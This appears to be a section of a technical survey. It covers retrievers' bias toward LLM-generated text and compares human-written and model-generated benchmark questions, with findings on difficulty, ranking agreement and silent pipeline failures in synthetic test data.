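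Averaged over ten neural retrievers and re-rankers, the Relative Δ for the top document was −17% on FEVER, −30% on Climate-FEVER and −29% on SciFact. Negative values mean the retrievers favoured model-generated text. The average was −39% on NQ-UTD, which uses recent questions, so the preference can't be explained entirely by old questions that Llama 2 might have memorized. HotpotQA was the only dataset where the average favoured human text, and the difference was slight.

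Dai and colleagues also report that better retrievers are more biased, with a correlation of −0.77 between ranking quality and Relative Δ. The correlation is based on ten models, whose average Relative Δ values all lie between −25% and −36%. It does not show that good retrieval requires source bias, and later results with other kinds of retriever suggest that good retrieval is possible without it.

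Cocktail represents the web imperfectly because a single model wrote all of its generated text and every human-written passage has exactly one generated counterpart.

### Retrievers without relevance training

The neural retrievers in the first report had all trained on MS MARCO, which pairs questions with passages that people labelled as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, checked whether source bias was already there before this training. They used unsupervised retrievers, which learn without human relevance labels, and tested them before and after training on MS MARCO. The table gives Relative Δ for the top document:

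| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3% | −75.9% | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4% | −71.4% | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Before the training, the retrievers had no common preference between human and generated text. E5 strongly favoured generated text on SciFact but human text on NQ320K. Source bias is therefore not built into neural retrieval.

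Training on MS MARCO left seven of the eight results favouring generated text, although preferences before training varied widely. Xion and Nejdl conclude that this training consistently shifts rankings towards generated text, but three of the eight results moved away from it. Those three had favoured generated text most strongly before training.

Some of these numbers are less reliable because the training damaged the retrievers. Hybrid-TQGen+ ranked a relevant abstract of either kind first for 46% of SciFact claims before training and under 10% afterwards, so its −75.9% is based on only about 29 of the 300 claims. Contriever's results are more reliable because its ranking quality did not collapse.

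The clearest evidence that training matters comes from comparing training on human-written passages with training on model-generated ones. Contriever scored +96.4% on NQ320K after training on that collection's human passages, but −49.7% after training on Llama 2's rewrites of them. A retriever trained on synthetic data may therefore favor generated evidence even before testing begins.

### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

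Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 neural retrievers on 14 of Cocktail's datasets. They measured how much of the top of the ranking each kind of text takes up:

$$\text{NDSR}_c@k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{\text{source}(d_i)=c\}\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}, \qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

$$\Delta\text{NDSR}@k = \text{NDSR}_{\text{human}}@k-\text{NDSR}_{\text{generated}}@k$$

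Here d with subscript i is the document in position i, and c is either human or generated. The first five positions have weights of about 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. Suppose a retriever puts generated documents in positions 1 and 3 and human ones in positions 2, 4 and 5. The weights of the human documents add up to 0.63 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 1.45, and those of the generated ones to 1 + 0.50 = 1.50. ΔNDSR@5 is (1.45 − 1.50) / 2.95 = −0.017, slightly in favour of generated text even though three of the five documents are human.

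The measure runs from −1 to 1 and ignores relevance, so a retriever that returned five irrelevant human-written passages would score 1. The next table gives the results for the three fact-checking datasets. An asterisk marks values not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Retriever | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on relevance labels** | | | |
| ANCE | −0.200 | −0.314 | −0.025* |
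| TAS-B | −0.029 | −0.083 | −0.058 |
| coCondenser | −0.037 | −0.153 | −0.049 |
| RetroMAE | −0.010 | −0.105 | −0.048 |
| DRAGON | −0.043 | −0.091 | −0.041 |
| **General-purpose embedding models** | | | |
| BGE | +0.040 | −0.038 | +0.011* |
| BCE | +0.306 | +0.642 | +0.015* |
| GTE | −0.027 | −0.080 | −0.079 |
| E5 | +0.031 | +0.215 | +0.004* |
| M3E | +0.031 | +0.123 | −0.206 |
| **Unsupervised** | | | |
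| Contriever | +0.028 | −0.003* | +0.017* |
| E5, unsupervised version | −0.008 | +0.017* | −0.101 |
| SimCSE | +0.031 | +0.070 | −0.059 |

The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured generated text in all 15 cases here, and in all 70 across the 14 datasets. The other eight varied. One of them, BGE, ranked FEVER evidence better than any of the five, with an NDCG@5 of 0.928 compared with 0.876 for DRAGON, so a retriever can rank evidence well without favouring generated text.

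Most of the preferences on FEVER are small. Apart from ANCE, the relevance-trained retrievers gave generated documents between 50.5% and 52.2% of the weight. ANCE gave them 60% on FEVER and 66% on Climate-FEVER.

Huang and colleagues then trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. On that dataset, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so human text's share of the weight dropped from 64% to just over half. SimCSE's score fell from +0.384 to −0.053. Across all datasets, 34 of the 42 scores moved towards generated text. The other eight scores had all been negative before the training, as in Xion and Nejdl's results.

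The two papers disagree about the finished version of E5, whose training included MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl found that it ranked generated text higher on both SciFact and NQ320K. Huang and colleagues found no clear preference on SciFact and a preference for human text on Natural Questions (+0.153). Their measure also counts irrelevant documents, and their Natural Questions passages are less than half as long as Xion and Nejdl's, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

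### How relevance labels could teach a preference for style

During relevance training, a retriever learns to score the passage labelled relevant above other passages. Any feature that separates the two groups helps it do this, even if the feature is unrelated to the question. Surface cues in answer pairs similarly reveal which answer is true.

Huang and colleagues found that relevant passages in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly more specific wording than the rest of the collection, with specificity measured by how rare the words are. Llama 2's rewrites differ from the human originals in the same two ways. The differences are modest. Perplexity is lower by 0.21 standard deviations in the relevant passages and by 0.27 in the rewrites.

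They also show how such a difference can enter a score. Suppose each document has content M and style A. In an idealised version of the training, the best possible score for a question q is, up to a constant for each question,

$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p_{\text{rel}}(M\mid q)}{p_{\text{non}}(M\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{rel}}(A\mid q,M)}{p_{\text{non}}(A\mid q,M)}$$

where p_rel is how common a feature is among relevant passages and p_non how common it is among the passages used as non-relevant examples. If 60% of the relevant passages with a certain content are polished but only 40% of the non-relevant ones are, a polished passage gains log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and an unpolished one loses as much. A rewrite and its original have nearly the same content, so even a small style term can decide which comes first.

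The direct evidence for this is weak. Across about 57.6 million question-passage pairs, the correlation between perplexity and retrieval score ranged from −0.033 to −0.021 for the five relevance-trained retrievers. Even the strongest accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The correlations for word rarity ranged from 0.003 to 0.012. They are statistically significant, but with so many pairs almost any correlation would be.

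Most of the variation in scores presumably comes from topic, so these correlations could hide a cue that decides which of two closely matched passages scores higher. Xion and Nejdl tested this directly by comparing each human passage with its rewrite. If low perplexity raised the score, the version with lower perplexity should usually have scored higher. With Contriever on SciFact, it did so only 42.2% of the time before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards, compared with 50% expected by chance.

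This counts against *Perplexity Trap* (2025), which argues that neural retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity. A weakness of the test is that Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to the retriever, and that layer may predict words poorly after the retriever's training has changed the embeddings. Perplexity may only be a rough marker of some other feature that generated and relevant passages share.

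The embeddings provide better evidence for a shared feature. To get a direction from human to generated text, Huang and colleagues subtracted the embedding of each human passage from that of its rewrite and averaged the differences. They used MS MARCO to compute a direction from non-relevant to relevant passages in the same way. On most datasets, the cosine similarity between the two directions was above 0.108, a level that random directions in 768 dimensions exceed less than 0.3% of the time. They also checked one retriever by randomly reversing individual human-to-generated differences 1,000 times, and the average similarity never reached the observed value.

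The existence of this overlap doesn't show that relevance training caused it. A stronger test would measure the overlap in the same retriever before and after that training.

The explanation is also incomplete. A retriever trained only on Natural Questions favoured generated text on all 14 datasets, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263. Yet when Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on human-written passages from NQ320K, all four favoured human-written text on that dataset. They leave open why some human-written training sets produce source bias and others do not.

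### Is it just length?

Llama 2's rewrites are usually shorter than the originals, and neural retrievers often favour short passages. Huang and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, write versions averaging 3% to 45% longer than the human-written originals, depending on the dataset.

The five relevance-trained retrievers still favoured generated text in 64 of 70 cases, so length can't be the only cause. But their average preference for it, measured by ΔNDSR@5, shrank by more than half when the generated passages were longer, from about −0.105 to −0.047. The change of model may have contributed to this drop.

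### Two ways to reduce the preference

Training can use non-relevant examples that resemble the relevant ones in style. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different non-relevant passages. "Hard" passages are ones that a search ranks highly for the question but nobody has labelled relevant to it. The table gives averages over 14 datasets:

| Non-relevant passages used in training | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
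|---|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus one hard passage from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only a hard passage from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| A hard passage chosen from those relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The last row shows that hard examples don't have to produce source bias if they come from the same pool as the relevant passages. Drawing them only from passages relevant to other questions lowers retrieval quality by 0.018 compared with the standard method in the second row. This method slightly improved retrieval on FEVER and Climate-FEVER, but NDCG@5 on SciFact fell from 0.452 to 0.435.

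The average of −0.023 also makes the method look better than it is, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. If the signs are ignored, the average preference fell by about half, from 0.099 to 0.050.

The other method needs no retraining. It removes from each passage's embedding v the part that lies along the human-to-generated direction n, a vector of length 1:

$$v' = v-\langle v,n\rangle\,n$$

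For example, if v is (3, 4) and n is (1, 0), the new embedding is (0, 4). Huang and colleagues estimated n from 1,100 pairs in datasets other than the one they were testing. Across the 14 datasets, the average preference fell to 13% of its original size for ANCE but only to 68% for DRAGON. The method also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 cases when a newer model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the rewrites.

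Removing the direction can overcorrect. On SciFact, ANCE went from −0.025 to +0.095, so it favoured human text more strongly than it had favoured model-generated text. Huang and colleagues don't report retrieval quality after this correction. The direction they remove overlaps with the one that separates relevant from non-relevant passages, so the correction could also remove information the retriever needs.

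### From rankings to answers

None of these studies gave the retrieved documents to a reader and graded its answers, so they don't show how much source bias changes a truthfulness score. The change would probably be small with Cocktail's documents, because the rewrites are supposed to keep the facts, and Ross and colleagues found that most readers answer about as well from paraphrases as from the original pages.

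The effect could be larger if the generated documents contain mistakes, as in the example with 100 questions. That would also depend on whether the retriever ranks false passages as highly as true ones, which Cocktail can't test because it has no deliberately false rewrites. Researchers could measure the effect by putting known errors into some of the generated passages and running the same reader on documents retrieved before and after correcting the retriever for source bias. They would also need to check that the correction had not changed how often the retriever finds relevant documents, since that alone could raise or lower the reader's score.

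## Human and generated versions of the same test

The most direct way to test whether authorship changes a benchmark's results is to build it twice, once with items written by people and once with items written by a model, and run the same models on both. Both versions need the same source passages, writing guidelines and scoring.

### Two reading tests, rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) generated new versions of two human-written tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can count, compare and calculate with numbers in a text. Both use Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and edits for passages from the original tests.

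Each CondaQA question comes with four versions of its passage. Suppose a passage reports that a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned, except for a guitar and a car. The question is whether he could play his guitar afterwards.

- The original passage makes the answer "yes".
- The paraphrase edit says the same thing without the phrase "with the exception of", so the answer is still "yes".
- The scope edit changes what the exception covers. Only the car survives, and the answer is "no".
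- The affirmative edit removes the exception. The fire destroys the guitar and the car too, and the answer is "no".

Bundle consistency is the share of questions a model answers correctly for all four passages. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50% accuracy on this bundle but zero consistency. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each passage would get all four right in only 41% of bundles (0.8⁴).

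DROP pairs each question with a compositional edit, a harder version that adds a step of reasoning. One original question is how much more a Jean-Michel Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The edited question is how much more one sold for in 2016 than those two combined. A pair counts as consistent only if the model answers both questions correctly.

### Getting a model to follow the guidelines

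The instructions written for people made poor prompts. At most a quarter of the CondaQA questions generated with them met the original guidelines, and prompts written from scratch raised this only to 37.5%. Both figures come from one researcher's judgments of samples of 16 questions.

Generating more questions than needed and filtering them helped much more. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, further calls to a language model checked them, and the software kept the first one that passed. For CondaQA, the checks rejected questions that ignored the negation, repeated it, or asked for a fact the passage states outright, and validity rose to 81.2%. Listing nine types of reasoning in the prompt raised validity for DROP from 43.8% to 75%, but a similar list for CondaQA lowered it from 81.2% to 37.5%.

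In larger samples, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 DROP questions were valid. The DROP prompt had scored 16 out of 16 in its last small trial, so small trials can overstate how well a prompt works. The share of valid edits ranged from 98.2% for affirmative edits to 65% for compositional ones. At these rates, people still have to read every item before it goes into a benchmark.

Gill and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 Turbo was reproducing questions it had seen in training. None of 50 generated CondaQA questions paraphrased a human question about the same passage. Nine of 50 DROP questions did, but some DROP passages have as many as 70 human questions, so some of the overlap could be due to chance.

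### What researchers preferred

Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human and generated items in random order and chose the one that better met the guidelines. The full results are closer to even than the paper's conclusion that they generally preferred the generated edits. For CondaQA questions, the percentages imply that they chose the generated question 11 times and the human one 10 times, with 10 ties. They preferred GPT-4 Turbo's paraphrase edits by 10 to 6, and the human compositional edits by 11 to 6.

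The preference for generated items looks clearer after the researchers drop the generated items that either the annotator or the paper's own judge found invalid, and becomes 8 to 3 on CondaQA questions. But they did not do the same for invalid human items, which gives the generated side an advantage. The annotators called 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human ones, so people looking for rule violations would have had little reason to reject most of the generated version.

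### Higher scores on the generated version

Gill and colleagues compared difficulty using only generated items they had judged valid. Three online annotators answered each question, and the question was kept if at least two agreed. The table gives each model's score on the human version, then on the generated one. Token F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference.

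| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA bundle consistency | DROP token F1 | DROP pair consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34 → 60 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22 → 44 |

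Most scores are higher on the generated version, and on DROP token F1 is 17 to 24 points higher. GPT-4 Turbo gained no special advantage from having written the questions. Its CondaQA accuracy was 3 points higher on the generated version, compared with 14 points for GPT-4o.

The main exception is Llama's bundle consistency, which is 15 points lower on the generated version than on the human one. This gap appeared in the main experiment, where each model answered for all four passages in one chat. It nearly disappeared when each passage had a separate chat, with Llama scoring 27.9% on the human version and 27.3% on the generated one.

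The paper also concludes that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones even for ranking models. On CondaQA, Llama falls from first to last in bundle consistency, and GPT-4o rises from last to first in accuracy. But each version has only about 44 bundles, and two bundles separate second place from last on the human version. On DROP, the five models rank in the same order by token F1 on both versions. The evidence that generated questions are easier is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change the rankings.

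Even the size of the DROP gap is uncertain. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human questions in this comparison and 84.8 on the generated ones, but it scored 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 human DROP questions. The passages in this comparison may be unusually hard, in which case GPT-4 Turbo wrote easy questions about them. It may instead be the chosen human questions that are unusually hard, in which case the generated ones may be about as hard as ordinary DROP questions. Testing the models on other human questions about the same passages would help show which explanation is right.

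Gill and colleagues also left out one of DROP's original guidelines, which required writers to produce questions that BiDAF, an early reading model, couldn't answer. Memorisation can't easily explain the gap, because the human versions had been public for years and any memorised answers would have raised the models' scores on them.

### Why a valid question can be easy

One DROP passage describes an American football game. To answer a human-written question about how many more yards the last touchdown covered than the first, a reader has to find both distances and subtract. GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. A reader can copy that answer without counting, because the passage describes his final touchdown as his second of the game.

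Validity checks reject questions that break a rule, but they don't select for harder questions among those that pass. Filtering may also remove hard questions, because a model may misunderstand a difficult question and reject it. Gill and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step prompts, which made the items more valid, also made them easier. They also point to the extra detail that people put into questions; human CondaQA questions average 27 words and generated ones 18.

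Prompting for difficulty would be expensive because each new prompt would need another round of validation, human answers and model runs. It could also produce contrived questions that are hard only for the models used to select them.

### From questions to whole documents

CondaQA and DROP test reading comprehension, but neither measures whether a model answers from a document when the document contradicts what it learned in training. It is reasonable to infer that easy generated questions would raise grounding scores too, because a model has to understand a document before it can answer from it.

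Generating the evidence documents is a bigger change than generating questions and small edits, as GPT-4 Turbo did. In that case, people had still written nearly all the text the models read. A generated document might be easier than a human-written one because it states its facts more plainly, or harder because it is vague.

Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) give some idea in *ABCD-LINK* of how whole generated documents differ from natural ones. To create pairs of documents with related sentences, they gave DeepSeek-R1 a real news article or research paper and had it write a second article or a peer review. By automatic measures, the generated news had a more varied vocabulary than natural news, while the generated reviews had a less varied vocabulary than natural reviews. Both kinds of generated text were somewhat more complex than the natural text.

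Human raters compared 30 natural and 30 generated documents for both news and paper reviews. Generated news matched natural news in fluency and coherence but scored lower on realism and specificity. Generated reviews scored higher than natural ones on fluency and coherence but lower on specificity and helpfulness to a paper's authors. The prompt for news asked for a different tone or editorial perspective, which may partly explain its lower realism scores.

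Low specificity matters most for grounding. An article that says spending "rose sharply" gives a test designer less to ask about than one that says it rose 4% to $3 billion. A model summarising the vague article has fewer figures to get wrong, but it may supply one from memory. Basch and colleagues did not test which effect is larger.

### Do generated questions rank systems correctly?

People who build retrieval-augmented systems often have no test questions about their own documents, so they have a model write some. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare such questions with human-written ones, and most find that systems score higher on the generated questions.

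The largest gaps are in retrieval. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested a university chatbot with 1,851 generated questions and 165 student questions that had an identifiable source page. The right page was among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions but only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. The full set of student questions, which included "Timetable?", averaged 6.8 words, while the generated questions averaged 15.7.

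Generated questions are not always easier, however. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) describes queries generated to resemble an official test set of queries based on vague recollections. Retrieval methods scored similarly on both sets, except for one that did significantly better on the official queries.

A system builder may care less about the score than about which system comes first. Studies often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

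$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here n is the number of systems, C is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs. If the tests put one pair in opposite orders, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A random ordering of four systems would give a τ at least that high one time in six, so a single high τ from so few systems is weak evidence.

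van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared rankings on four collections, with about 100 human and 100 generated questions for each. When they varied only the retrieval settings, τ averaged 0.84 for one measure of word overlap with the reference answers and 0.67 for similarity in meaning. When they varied the reader model instead, agreement was often low and sometimes negative. They suggest that generated questions are simpler and that GPT-4o, which wrote them, may have favoured its own style. With four or five systems per ranking, they did not test for statistical significance.

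In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) used 51 human queries and 31 generated ones, and found moderate to high agreement among search systems entered in a 2023 competition. They also report that GPT-based systems did better when GPT-4 wrote the queries or judged the results. The evidence for favouritism in judging is mixed, since GPT-4's judgments gave GPT-based systems a small extra advantage on one measure but no significant one on NDCG. GPT-4 also gave all kinds of systems higher scores than people did, and this effect was much larger.

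Agreement on one measure doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, generated questions from the documents behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another test that requires facts from several passages. Three reader models came out in the same order for correctness on the human and generated questions. But the next table shows their faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved documents support an answer and so the closest measure here to grounding:

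| Reader | HotpotQA, human | HotpotQA, generated | MuSiQue, human | MuSiQue, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.627 | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.563 | 0.874 | 0.571 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.700 | 0.883 |

Gemma scores 20 points below Gemini on the human MuSiQue questions but ties with it on the generated ones, so someone choosing between them with the generated test would see no difference in grounding. A likely reason is that the retriever found 93% of the relevant documents for the generated questions and 54% for the human ones. A model that gets the right documents has fewer gaps to fill from memory. TRIAD builds each question from documents that a similarity search has already grouped together, so a similar search can easily find those documents again.

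The high scores also make it harder to detect the benefit of a better retriever. Switching to one of Google's embedding models raised correctness on the human MuSiQue questions from 0.269 to 0.323 but slightly lowered it on the generated ones. Brehme and Jatowt describe the trends as similar overall, but they were evaluating their own method.

Human questions can be a poor basis for ranking too. Kucia and Gawlik report that the best retriever on generated questions was not the best on student questions, but the difference on the student set was about three questions out of 165. Always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the student asked, would have matched the best retriever. Their stronger result is that 49% of all 322 student questions had no single page that answered them. The generated set had no such questions, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot declined when it should.

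### When generation fails without anyone noticing

All these comparisons depend on the generated items being what the designer intended. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, reports a case in which they were not. Ballı tested whether language models could pick the accurate answer from a pair, using Turkish answers written by DeepSeek. The judge model GLM chose correctly on about 64% of the Turkish pairs, compared with 96% of English pairs from HaluEval.

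The gap looked real because it appeared with 50 items and again with 500. Ballı's explanation, that GLM had limited training on Turkish, was plausible. When Gemini wrote the answers instead, GLM got every pair right, which seemed to show an interaction between the writer and the judge.

When he read the items, he found that his software had applied the same five-token limit to the judges' one-letter verdicts and to DeepSeek's answers. In 81% of pairs, the false answer was only the start of a phrase such as "Of course". In 12%, it was identical to the true answer, so no judge could have chosen correctly. After he raised the limit, 98.8% of the items were valid and GLM's accuracy was 100% on a sample of 80.

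Adding more items could not have revealed the fault, because it affected all of them. It did show in the length of the answers, which averaged about two words for DeepSeek and about 45 for Gemini. But Ballı had seen that difference before he read the items and had made it part of his explanation.

He recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of writer, language and prompt before computing any results. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number n needed to see at least one faulty item with probability C is

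$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item requires a sample of 13 items when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. Twenty items are enough to find a broken pipeline, but about a third of the time they would miss a fault that affects 5% of items.

Software can do some of this checking when a false answer comes from a fixed change to a true one. Ballı wrote a program to replace a number in each of 50 sentences and made it skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 unchanged sentences. This comparison can show that a sentence changed, but it can't show that the new sentence is false.

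### When generated tests are the better choice

Generating test questions saves money on writing, but some of the savings go toward checking. Gill and colleagues paid annotators $2,000 for the preference study and the answers, and Gill's team also read passages more than a thousand times themselves. The savings are greatest when a test needs many simple items. Kucia and Gawlik's generated questions covered 165 sources, while the student questions that could be scored covered only 53, so the generated set was better at finding pages the retriever could never reach. They recommend adding 50 to 100 real questions before deploying a system.

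A designer can also replace generated items once models have trained on them, as with RIKER's template-built documents. But generation may be most useful for varying one thing at a time. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes test suites built to probe specific failures under controlled conditions. Brehme and Jatowt, for example, gave models generated questions with only irrelevant documents. Gemini and Gemma identified the documents as insufficient in over 99% of cases, and GPT-5-nano did so in about 94%. As with the knowledge-gap canaries, correct answers from memory counted as errors.

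When a designer changes only the documents in this way, it matters less that generated questions are easier on average, unless scores are so close to 100% that they hide the difference.
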